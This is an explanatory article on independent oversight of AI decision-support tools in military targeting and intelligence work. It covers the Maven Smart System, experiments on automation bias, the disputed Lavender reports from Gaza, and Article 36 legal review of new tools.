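# Independent oversight of AI decision-support tools in military and intelligence use

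## What the tools do and who checks them

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to produce analyses, predictions or recommendations for a human decision-maker. Armed forces use these systems to find vehicles in satellite images, rank possible targets and match weapons to targets. Intelligence agencies use them to search intercepted communications and pick out people for closer study. The officer or analyst using the tool may check its results, as may colleagues such as military lawyers and test engineers, and outside bodies such as courts, parliaments and inspectorates (standing bodies with a legal right to examine an intelligence agency's files and systems). Independent oversight here means checking by a body that has its own right to information and that the tool's user cannot appoint, dismiss, instruct or silence.

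### Software that recommends, weapons that act

Early decision-support software, from the 1970s, ran on decision trees (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). A person who doubted an answer could in principle trace the rule behind it. Developers now train these systems on large volumes of data, and it is often hard to follow how an input leads to an output.

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort the tools by function. Descriptive tools collect and organise data, predictive tools find patterns in past data to estimate what is likely to happen, and prescriptive tools recommend a course of action. One system may do all three at once. A tool's function affects how reviewers can check its output afterwards. They can mark a description such as "There is a launcher in this field" right or wrong if they can establish the ground truth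 (the fact against which an output is judged). They can check a prediction only against later events, and if the army strikes first, the predicted event may never happen. To judge a recommendation, they need a standard for what the better course would have been, and competent officers can disagree about that.

Unlike these tools, an autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention once someone activates it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two technologies. An autonomous weapon operates only during a mission, whereas militaries can use decision-support systems in almost every phase of targeting. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it will attack unless something prevents it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm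 only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

The border between decision support and autonomous weapons can depend on a setting. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages the selected target by itself. Rules based on the category can miss how people actually use the machine. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. They attribute the light scrutiny of such software to a presumption that it preserves human judgment. They reject that presumption because the system has already narrowed the options by the time the human looks at them.

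### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main AI decision-support tool is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 when its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main contractor. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), "Maven" is the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects in images, while the Smart System is the platform that shows those models' output alongside other intelligence. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Since then, the system has gained language models that let users ask it questions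 in ordinary English.

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said at an event that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the same event, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI official, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to Congress in May 2026, Stanley described the gain in speed as "from days into seconds" in one passage and, for coordinating targeting across the Middle East, "from weeks to hours" in another.

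These measures cover reach and speed but include no error rate. On accuracy, Nadibaidze and colleagues record a general claim by the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has managed part of Maven, that its models match or beat humans at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. The claim may well be true, but the agency runs the models, so an outsider would want to see the test.

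### From an image to a strike

Suppose an enemy unit has parked a missile launcher at the edge of a village. A satellite photographs the area, computer-vision models scan the image, and one of them labels an object as a launcher. At one US Army corps, such detections appear in Maven as a layer that the whole staff can see in real time, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. At this stage the output only describes what the model detected, and it may be wrong. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the same corps developed the system, reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

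Someone must then nominate the launcher as a target. The staff vets the nomination by checking the intelligence behind it, and validates it by checking it against the law and the commander's orders. If it passes, the launcher goes on a prioritised list. Objects that the force may not attack, or may attack only under conditions, go on restricted lists, as the Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* sets out. AI can also be used at this stage to propose or rank targets.

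The legal check applies international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least reduce, harm to civilians. To assess proportionality, the staff needs a collateral-damage estimate, which is a forecast of the civilian deaths, injuries and destruction that a given weapon would cause at the target.

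The source of that estimate is a weak point. In a hypothetical example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the AI system ranks the targets, estimates the collateral damage for each and proposes pairings of aircraft and munition. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only the forces already in the area, and the system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the added risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. All three rely on numbers from the same software, so if it has missed the families in the next house, the lawyer will miss them too unless someone in the room has another source. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, writes that the Pentagon has reportedly used AI in Iran even to evaluate whether its targeting is legal, which would mean using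 AI both to help choose targets and to check those choices.

The chain of command approves strikes, and Maven transmits the requests and the decisions. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a detected target, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in one interface. Finally, analysts assess what the strike did and store their findings, often in the same system. Overhead sensors can show that a building has collapsed but are much worse at showing who was inside, so a force that relies on them can record a strike as a success without learning that it killed the wrong people. Examining the damage was not enough to establish what had gone wrong when a strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab in 2026.

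### From phone records to a report

Intelligence work follows a similar process, but its results are often less visible. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme that reportedly gathered metadata from Pakistan's mobile network, meaning records of calls and locations but not what people said. Machine-learning algorithms compared people's travel and contacts with the patterns expected of couriers for terrorist groups and gave each person a score, with high scores marking suspected couriers. The scores informed counter-terrorism operations, including drone strikes, though probably as one source among several.

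Before anyone acts on a score, an analyst looks into the flagged person and decides whether to write a report. This is difficult because most flagged people can be innocent even when the tool rarely flags an innocent person. If, to use invented numbers, 100 of a million phone users are couriers and the tool wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent people, it will flag about 1,000 innocent people and at most 100 couriers. At least nine in ten of the names the analyst receives will then be wrong. A report sent to another agency may include the name but not the odds that the flag is wrong. The person named usually never hears of it and so cannot challenge it in court, whereas a missile strike leaves physical evidence and witnesses.

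### Operators, colleagues and outsiders

In operator approval, the person using the tool accepts or rejects its output. Officials also call this human-in-the-loop assurance, and it is the safeguard they cite most readily. Its one real advantage is that it comes before the harm. But the operator normally judges one output at a time, under time pressure, and is prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily or to miss what it does not flag. Probasco found that in the corps that developed Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people could match the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, with one person making each decision, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

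Internal review is done by people in the same ministry, force or agency who do not operate the tool, such as legal advisers and test offices. It existed long before Maven. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page Pentagon manual on target development that warned, in bold type, that failures of due diligence could have "negative strategic repercussions". Internal reviewers hold the clearances, know the work and can often get a fault repaired within weeks, but they also share the organisation's goals. Testers and evaluators joined the exercises in which the corps refined Maven, but the corps commander measured progress by how efficiently the unit found and struck targets. That measure is sensible for building a fast system, but it gives those involved little reason to count the civilians the system misidentifies.

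Independent oversight usually happens after decisions are made and can examine many of them together. An inspector or auditor can therefore notice patterns that no single operator could, such as the tool failing far more often in one district than in another. But an oversight body can easily call itself independent, and five questions help to test whether it is.

1. Who appoints and dismisses the reviewer? A reviewer whom the minister or commander can remove has a reason to be gentle.
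2. Who pays? A budget that the reviewed organisation controls is a slower way of removing someone.
3. What may the reviewer see? Access to raw inputs, rejected recommendations and the system itself is worth far more than a briefing.
4. Are the findings published? Secrecy will often limit this, so it also matters who decides what to black out.
5. Can the reviewer stop anything? Some can halt the use of a tool or quash a decision, while others can only recommend.

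The military lawyer in the targeting cell provides internal review, however conscientious they are. The lawyer serves in and is paid by the same armed force as the commander, sees largely what the staff and the software present, and gives confidential advice that the commander may be free to reject. Outside bodies are often independent in some of these respects but not others. For example, a parliamentary committee may publish whatever it likes but depend on the ministry for every document. An inspectorate may be able to open any file but have to publish a censored summary.

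Outsiders also need to know whom to question. The Pentagon office that runs Maven became the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, after a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the government. Its website now names only its two top officials. That November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven programme.

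### The exemption from civilian AI law

The new laws on AI mostly do not cover defence. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. The act's duties for high-risk systems, which include human oversight and automatic logs (a system's records of its own operation), therefore do not apply to an army's targeting software. A supplier that sells one product to both police forces and armies must still comply with the act, because the product does not serve the excluded purposes exclusively, but the army's own use remains outside it. The act's preamble justifies the exclusion partly because public international law is the more suitable framework for the use of lethal force, and partly because national security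 remains the responsibility of each member state.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in the same year. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. States also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national-security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. The treaty therefore restates a general duty that already covers intelligence agencies' tools, but it gives nobody new powers to enforce that duty.

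Outside overseers of these systems have to draw their authority from laws on other subjects. For weapons and targeting, they rely mainly on humanitarian law and the rules on military investigations; for intelligence, on human-rights law and the surveillance statutes that give inspectorates and courts their powers. Parliaments can also use their control of budgets. Legislators wrote most of these rules for human decisions and paper files, so it is often open to interpretation whether an inspector may demand a model's test results or a record of the targets it proposed.

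## What a human operator's approval can and cannot assure

Operator approval prevents harm only if the operator can recognise a wrong output and stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a need for both understanding and control, and warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Someone approving targets or intelligence reports needs enough time, some information from outside the tool, the skill to interpret it, and the freedom to refuse. The US directive on autonomous weapons uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not by itself settle how much time, information, skill or freedom is enough.

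### What approval needs

During the Iraq war in 2003, crews of US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Cummings (2006) reports in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that the crews had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, lacked training, and worked with confusing and often incorrect displays. With these problems, a longer countdown might not have saved the aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) add in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that established practice favoured the automated settings. To intervene, an operator therefore had to doubt the display and depart from routine within ten seconds.

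More time does not help an operator who has no other information to check. If a family has moved in beside a launcher since a satellite photograph was taken, the photograph will not show it. To find out, the operator needs a drone feed, a call to troops nearby or a report from someone who knows the village.

Skill is harder to secure because using the tool can erode it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described as an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the system fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this point to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Users who must approve step after step develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents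 concerns software developers, so it applies to targeting staff by analogy. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after its help ended. An analyst who learned the job on a faulty tool may therefore repeat the tool's mistakes in the unaided judgment that should catch them.

An operator's freedom to refuse a recommendation depends partly on rank and rules, but small obstacles and incentives matter too. An operator may have the right to reject any recommendation but know that rejecting one requires a written justification, while approving it takes one click. A commander who measures a unit by decisions per hour penalises operators for taking time to check, even if nobody orders them to approve.

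### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists call it an omission error when a person misses a problem that the tool did not flag, and a commission error when the person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights while watching for 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that it could fail and that the gauges were always right. Those with the aid still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

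Even so, the students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, averaging 88.67 against 83.68 for those without it. An aid can therefore improve overall results while making people worse at catching its mistakes, which they are supposed to do when they approve its output. The students followed the aid even though they thought it was fallible. They estimated its reliability at about 81%, when the true figure was 94%.

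One possible remedy is to make people answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) required participants in flight simulations to justify their strategies and results. By Cummings' account, these participants made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat-identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students whom the researchers did not hold accountable.

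Results for professionals are less encouraging. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Working pilots already answer for their flying, as officers do for their strikes, so a further reminder may add little. The effect of accountability may depend on whether the operator expects someone to examine the particular decision and ask for reasons. If so, regular outside review could improve approvals as well as catch bad ones, though none of these experiments tested that.

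Requiring more people to sign off is a doubtful safeguard, because people tend to feel less responsible for a task they share with a group. Cummings suggests that people can also treat the computer as a member of the group and shift responsibility onto it. Cummings calls the resulting psychological distance from one's own actions a "moral buffer".

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft with some features hidden and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants received a suggestion, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

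Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge causing overconfidence. But switching can also correct an error. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit and no hidden features, participants identified only 2.65 of five aircraft correctly, about as many as they would have by chance, and a person who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who follows an algorithm's advice than of how much harm following it does.

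Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured the harm more directly by giving people worthless advice. In a simulated drone operation, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. They then had to recall which symbol had accompanied one of the images. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants, who had been reminded that mistakes could kill children, then made a final identification and chose whether to fire a missile.

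| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants' accuracy after the machine disagreed with them was worse than guessing. The machine's friendly face had little effect. Participants still reversed their decisions 65.1% of the time when the machine gave its verdict only in a text box, which resembles a military screen more than a talking robot does.

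Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble real targeting, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise. Their participants relied on a fleeting memory and had no second source to consult, while targeting staff usually have more to go on. But like the participants, who received no feedback on their accuracy, an analyst may never find out whether the person targeted was a fighter, and so cannot learn from experience when to distrust the tool.

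### Cadets and language models

Most subjects in these experiments were civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When given advice, the cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds and the civilians in 23%. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the source had been extensively tested, but this made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at matching their trust to the evidence.

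This is the best evidence so far that the results for the general public overstate the problem among soldiers, but it has gaps. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, so the cadets needed advice less to begin with. The civilians also took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, and cadets are not yet officers working night shifts in a war.

It was sensible for the cadets to trust an aid more when it was described as well tested. But the researchers had set at random whether the advice was correct, so the description had no bearing on its accuracy, and the cadets had no way to know this. Similarly, an officer who relies on a tool because the test office approved it is passing on that office's judgment, and if the test was poor, the officer's approval will not correct for it.

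A more accurate tool can weaken the human check. Lyell and Coiera (2016), whom Kahn and colleagues cite, reported that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If the same holds for targeting, a better tool will make fewer errors, but operators will catch a smaller share of those that remain. Training does not remove the problem entirely. According to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits, interface design contributes to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

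Operators may also be less sceptical than they believe. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. Their account may be accurate, and moral questions may invite more doubt than identifying aircraft does. But Skitka's students also doubted their aid, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

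Language models can now supply a fluent explanation with each recommendation. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested whether such explanations help people who are using an AI to predict someone's income or whether an offender will commit another crime. Adding a language model's analysis, in either of two formats, made no significant difference to accuracy or to overreliance, meaning the share of the AI's mistakes that participants accepted. These were civilian tasks, but the result fits the earlier point about information, since an explanation does not necessarily add any fact from outside the system.

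### The Lavender case

The most widely discussed report of approval failing in war concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's military used in Gaza. In *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) reported that the army had used AI to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 based on how many characteristics they matched. The list of people with high scores reportedly reached 37,000 at one point. Unnamed intelligence officers said the military knew the system was only 90% accurate in identifying militants. In a passage that Longreads (2024) excerpted, one source described staff as a "rubber stamp" who gave each target about "20 seconds", just enough to make sure the target was male.

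The Israeli military denies the central claim. It said in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024) that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one, and that its information systems are merely tools for analysts. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

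The accounts differ on whether the software predicted anything, but their disagreement about what analysts did once they had a name is more important. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing later press reporting, they attribute the controversy to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, there would still be a fault, but it would lie in the commanders' threshold rather than the analysts' speed. A commander sets such a threshold for thousands of cases, and an analyst who follows it faithfully has no occasion to question it.

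Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But nobody outside the military has been able to establish how analysts used the tools. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

If the reported figures are right, a list of 37,000 people with a 10% error rate contains 3,700 who should not be on it. Reviewing each name for twenty seconds would take one analyst about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

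The first of these sums depends on 10% being the share of listed people who were not militants. It cannot be the share of all civilians whom the system wrongly flagged, because Gaza has about two million residents and the list would then have held some 200,000 innocent people. The 10% figure also depends on who counted as a militant. Fortune notes that the dataset included some civil defence workers, and if the military classed such people as militants, flagging them would not have counted as an error. According to the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, the 37,000 names date from the first six weeks of the war, so they are not a total for the whole conflict.

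The figure of 3,700 is not a count of wrongful deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and a strike on a correctly identified militant can also kill neighbours. The 206 hours cover only the check on the name, not any work on finding the person, estimating the harm to civilians or approving the strike.

What the analysts checked matters more than how long they took. Confirming that the target is male can reveal an error only if the person is a woman. If the system has mistaken a man for his cousin, the check will miss the error whether it takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

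### Comparing operators with outside reviewers

Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they cause harm, from systemic oversight, which looks for faults across many outputs and can lead to retraining or redesign. They add a compliance layer that enforces rules and contracts. All three can exist inside one organisation, so a reviewer who looks at many cases is not necessarily independent. The table compares the operator with an independent reviewer who can look across cases.

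| | Operator approval | Independent oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Unit examined | Usually one output | A pattern across many cases, or one case in depth |
| Timing | Before anyone acts, sometimes within seconds | Usually weeks to years afterwards |
| Information | The tool's display, live feeds and local knowledge | Files, logs and outcomes, as far as the law gives access |
| Incentives | Shares the unit's goals and bears the cost of delay | No stake in the unit's speed, but may rely on its cooperation |
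| Errors each can detect | An output that conflicts with what the operator sees or knows | Uneven error rates, bad thresholds, operators who approve everything |
| Power to act | Can reject the output at once | Ranges from advice to halting a tool, but cannot undo a strike |

An operator can stop some errors that no one else can. Suppose the tool correctly identifies a missile launcher and the commander approves an attack. Two minutes before launch, the operator sees on a drone feed that a school bus has broken down beside the launcher. The tool's output was correct when the commander relied on it, and any inspector would review the strike only long afterward. At best, the inspector could establish whether the operator saw the bus and had the authority to call off the attack.

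Other errors are almost invisible to the person approving. In a hypothetical intelligence agency, 50 analysts each review 40 flagged people a month, or 2,000 in all. A hundred of those people were flagged because they bought second-hand phones that had once belonged to suspects. Each analyst sees about two such cases a month, and in both the phone's history looks incriminating. A reviewer who investigated all 100 might find that 80% have no link to any suspect, compared with 5% of the other people flagged. An analyst with two cases has too few to notice the pattern, and often never learns how either turned out.

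An operator's pattern of approvals can itself need review. If an operator accepts 99% of recommendations, the tool may be excellent or the operator may have stopped checking them. To find out which, someone has to identify recommendations that were wrong and see how many the operator rejected.

The case for keeping operators in the decision is nevertheless strong. They may know things that no database records, such as that a road is closed on market days or that an informant has a grudge. At the US Army corps that developed Maven, soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. Operators can also bring a reluctance to kill that a score lacks. In both of Holbrook's experiments, people who had first identified a target as civilian were less likely to reverse their decision than people who had first identified it as an enemy. Above all, an operator's doubt can save someone's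 life, whereas an inspector's report a year later would come too late.

But a human veto can also introduce errors. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a case of algorithm aversion, the unwarranted rejection of a machine's advice. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and the crew overrode it under stress. Cummings puts more weight on the display, which did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing, so controllers had to work this out themselves. They believed the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing away.

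The experiments suggest that operators are least likely to object when the tool is usually right, which is also when a commander has most reason to trust their approval. This is a reason not to rely on operators alone, even if they are not careless. A commander's legal responsibility for a strike is a reason to insist on careful checks, but it is not evidence of how often those checks fail.

Better working conditions could make approval more reliable. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points, rotating staff to keep them attentive, and regular practice to maintain their skills. Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Such measures have reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, a task quite different from choosing targets. They would also slow decisions.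 At five minutes per decision, a 20-person targeting cell would make 240 decisions an hour, while the Army's goal is 1,000.

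## Legal review before a tool is used

Lawyers can review an armed force's decision to use a new tool before operators see any of its recommendations. They assess whether the force can use the tool lawfully, and on what conditions. A treaty requires such reviews for weapons, but lawyers disagree about whether this requirement also covers software that only makes recommendations.

### The duty in Article 36

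Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes this as a gatekeeping role. The state must keep a weapon out of use if every use would be unlawful, and restrict its use if only some uses would be. Reviewers must consider every rule of international law that binds their state, not just humanitarian law.

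More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Israel and the United States review theirs without having joined. The US does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. On that view, the Pentagon could narrow its reviews by rewriting its policy.

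Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure, so a state may set up a standing committee or assign the review to one official in the defence ministry. The state has no duty to publish the result. A commander in the field may also conduct a review with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that this would always work for AI, because a commander at the front may lack the technical knowledge and be unable to reach anyone who has it. Reviewers must understand how developers trained a system and what the test results mean, but they need not be engineers.

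### Whether software that recommends is covered

The protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". Lawyers generally use "means" for weapons and the equipment that goes with them, and "method" for the way a force uses them.

States' published definitions of a weapon differ. A US Defense Department definition from the 2000s confined weapon systems to components that directly injure people or damage property, which software that adds a building to a target list does not do. Australia's 2005 instruction on weapons reviews included "targeting devices" in its definition of a weapon. Neither definition was written with machine learning in mind, but a laser designator raises the same difficulty because it marks a target for a bomb and harms nobody by itself.

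Two main arguments support the narrow reading, which holds that a tool that only recommends is not a weapon. The first is that armies plan strikes with maps, radios and spreadsheets, and reviewers would have far too much to review if everything that informs an attack were a means of warfare. The second is that a person decides whether to act on the output, so the harm comes from that decision. The second argument is weaker when people tend to follow the tool, as the experiments on automation bias suggest they often do.

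The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that states have mandated to promote the law of armed conflict, reads Article 36 more broadly. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* says the duty covers AI built into weapons, as a means of warfare, and AI that influences how forces use weapons, as a method of warfare. The next sentence says, more cautiously, that states "should also" review AI used in military decision-making if it affects the use of weapons, enables cyber operations or forms part of detention operations. A target-nomination tool fits both descriptions, so it is not entirely clear whether the ICRC considers reviewing it a legal duty or good practice, and a ministry that wanted to avoid a review could cite the weaker sentence.

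Some legal scholars would decide tool by tool whether a legal review is needed. They ask whether the tool makes humanitarian law harder to apply, is integral to military decisions, significantly affects operations and contributes to offensive capability. Software that ranks targets for an army corps would probably meet all four criteria, while payroll software would meet none. A weather model that planners use to schedule air strikes is harder to classify.

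A separate argument for legal review does not depend on the definitions in Article 36. Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions requires states to "respect and ensure respect" for humanitarian law. The ICRC stated in 2019 that the duty to review new weapons also follows from this article, and Buchan agrees. But he notes that this duty is narrower, because it covers only humanitarian law and applies only before a state fields a weapon, not while it studies or develops one. His argument concerns weapons, means and methods, so extending it to decision support takes a further step, but Common Article 1 is not restricted to any class of object. A state that fielded a targeting tool without asking whether its staff could use it lawfully would struggle to show that it had ensured respect for the law.

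The broad reading is more convincing for a tool that a force uses every day to find targets. The force's bombs may have passed their reviews decades ago, and they work the same way whoever chooses the target. The way the force chooses targets has changed. But no international court has settled the question, and a state that prefers the narrow reading can keep to it without breaking any rule it accepts.

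### Reviewing a target-nomination tool

Consider a hypothetical tool that scans satellite images of a rural province and nominates vehicles as possible missile launchers. The legal review begins with the tool's intended use. "Supporting targeting" is too vague to review, so the lawyers need to write down who will use the tool, what it may nominate (for example, vehicles but not people), how many nominations the staff will handle in a shift, and what other information the staff will have about each vehicle.

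The lawyers then identify the applicable rules. Distinction requires staff to be able to tell launchers from civilian vehicles, and precaution requires them to verify each nomination. Proportionality depends on who is nearby, and this tool provides no information about that. The review should therefore state that a nomination is not evidence that the area is free of civilians. If the supplier later adds an estimate of civilian presence, that estimate will need its own supporting evidence. The ICRC stresses that the people using a system, not the system, must comply with the law. The lawyers are therefore assessing whether these staff can make lawful decisions with this tool and this workload.

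The lawyer then reviews the test evidence. Suppose the developers tested the tool on 500 images of launchers and 1,500 images of other vehicles. It found 460 of the launchers, or 92%, and wrongly flagged 60 of the other vehicles, or 4%. But 100 of the other vehicles were long ones, such as water tankers and mobile cranes, and the tool wrongly flagged 28% of these, compared with about 2% of the rest. A lawyer who saw only the overall false-alarm rate of 4% might approve the tool for a farming province where water tankers are common.

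The lawyers could reject the tool or set conditions on its use. They might require staff to have a second source, not derived from the same image, before nominating any vehicle based on the tool's output. This would be consistent with the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which says that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information. A tired officer can forget a rule that appears only in a manual, so the force could set the software to block a nomination until someone enters the second source. Even then, someone could enter a worthless source to get past the screen.

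A named official should approve a specific version of the tool for a specific use, with the conditions and any dissent attached. The approval is less reliable if that official also manages the programme and has promised delivery by a certain date.

Finally, the review should list the changes that would require a new one:

- Retraining can fix one fault and introduce another. A model that has learned to ignore water tankers may start to miss launchers disguised as tankers.
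- New data can alter the kind of evidence behind a nomination. If the developers add mobile-phone locations, the tool may in effect begin to nominate people.
- In a new theatre, the enemy may use different launchers and civilians may drive different trucks. The ICRC warns that training data can lose its value rapidly once a conflict begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other.

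Some important changes to a tool don't alter its model. If a commander lowers the tool's threshold for nominating a vehicle from 90% confidence to 70%, the staff will receive more nominations and probably more wrong ones. Connecting the tool to other software is another such change. The ICRC points out that when several decision-support systems feed one another, an error in one can spread through the whole process. Separate reviews of each component could miss this.

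But if every change needed a full review, repairs would be slow. The soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed needed a fix soon, and a delay could have put civilians at risk too. Reviewers could agree in advance that minor retraining requires only a repeat of the original tests, while a new type of target or a new theatre requires a new legal review. The force would then need a reliable record of which version it was using on any given day.

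### Legal advice on a particular strike

A legal review covers a tool's expected use, often months before an attack. Article 57 of the protocol, which governs the attack itself, requires precautions. It also requires those in charge to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

Under Article 82, states must make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary". The article does not require a lawyer to approve every strike, and the commander remains responsible for the decision whatever the lawyer advises.

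The legal adviser at a strike has to judge that particular attack, even when a review has already found the tool lawful in general. For example, the launcher-finding tool might pass its review on the condition that staff use a second source, then nominate a long vehicle beside a farmhouse on a night when cloud blocks the drone that normally provides one. The adviser can object to this strike, but will know to be suspicious of long vehicles only if the targeting cell has received the results of the review. If the review is in a classified file at the ministry, the adviser may see only a confidence score.

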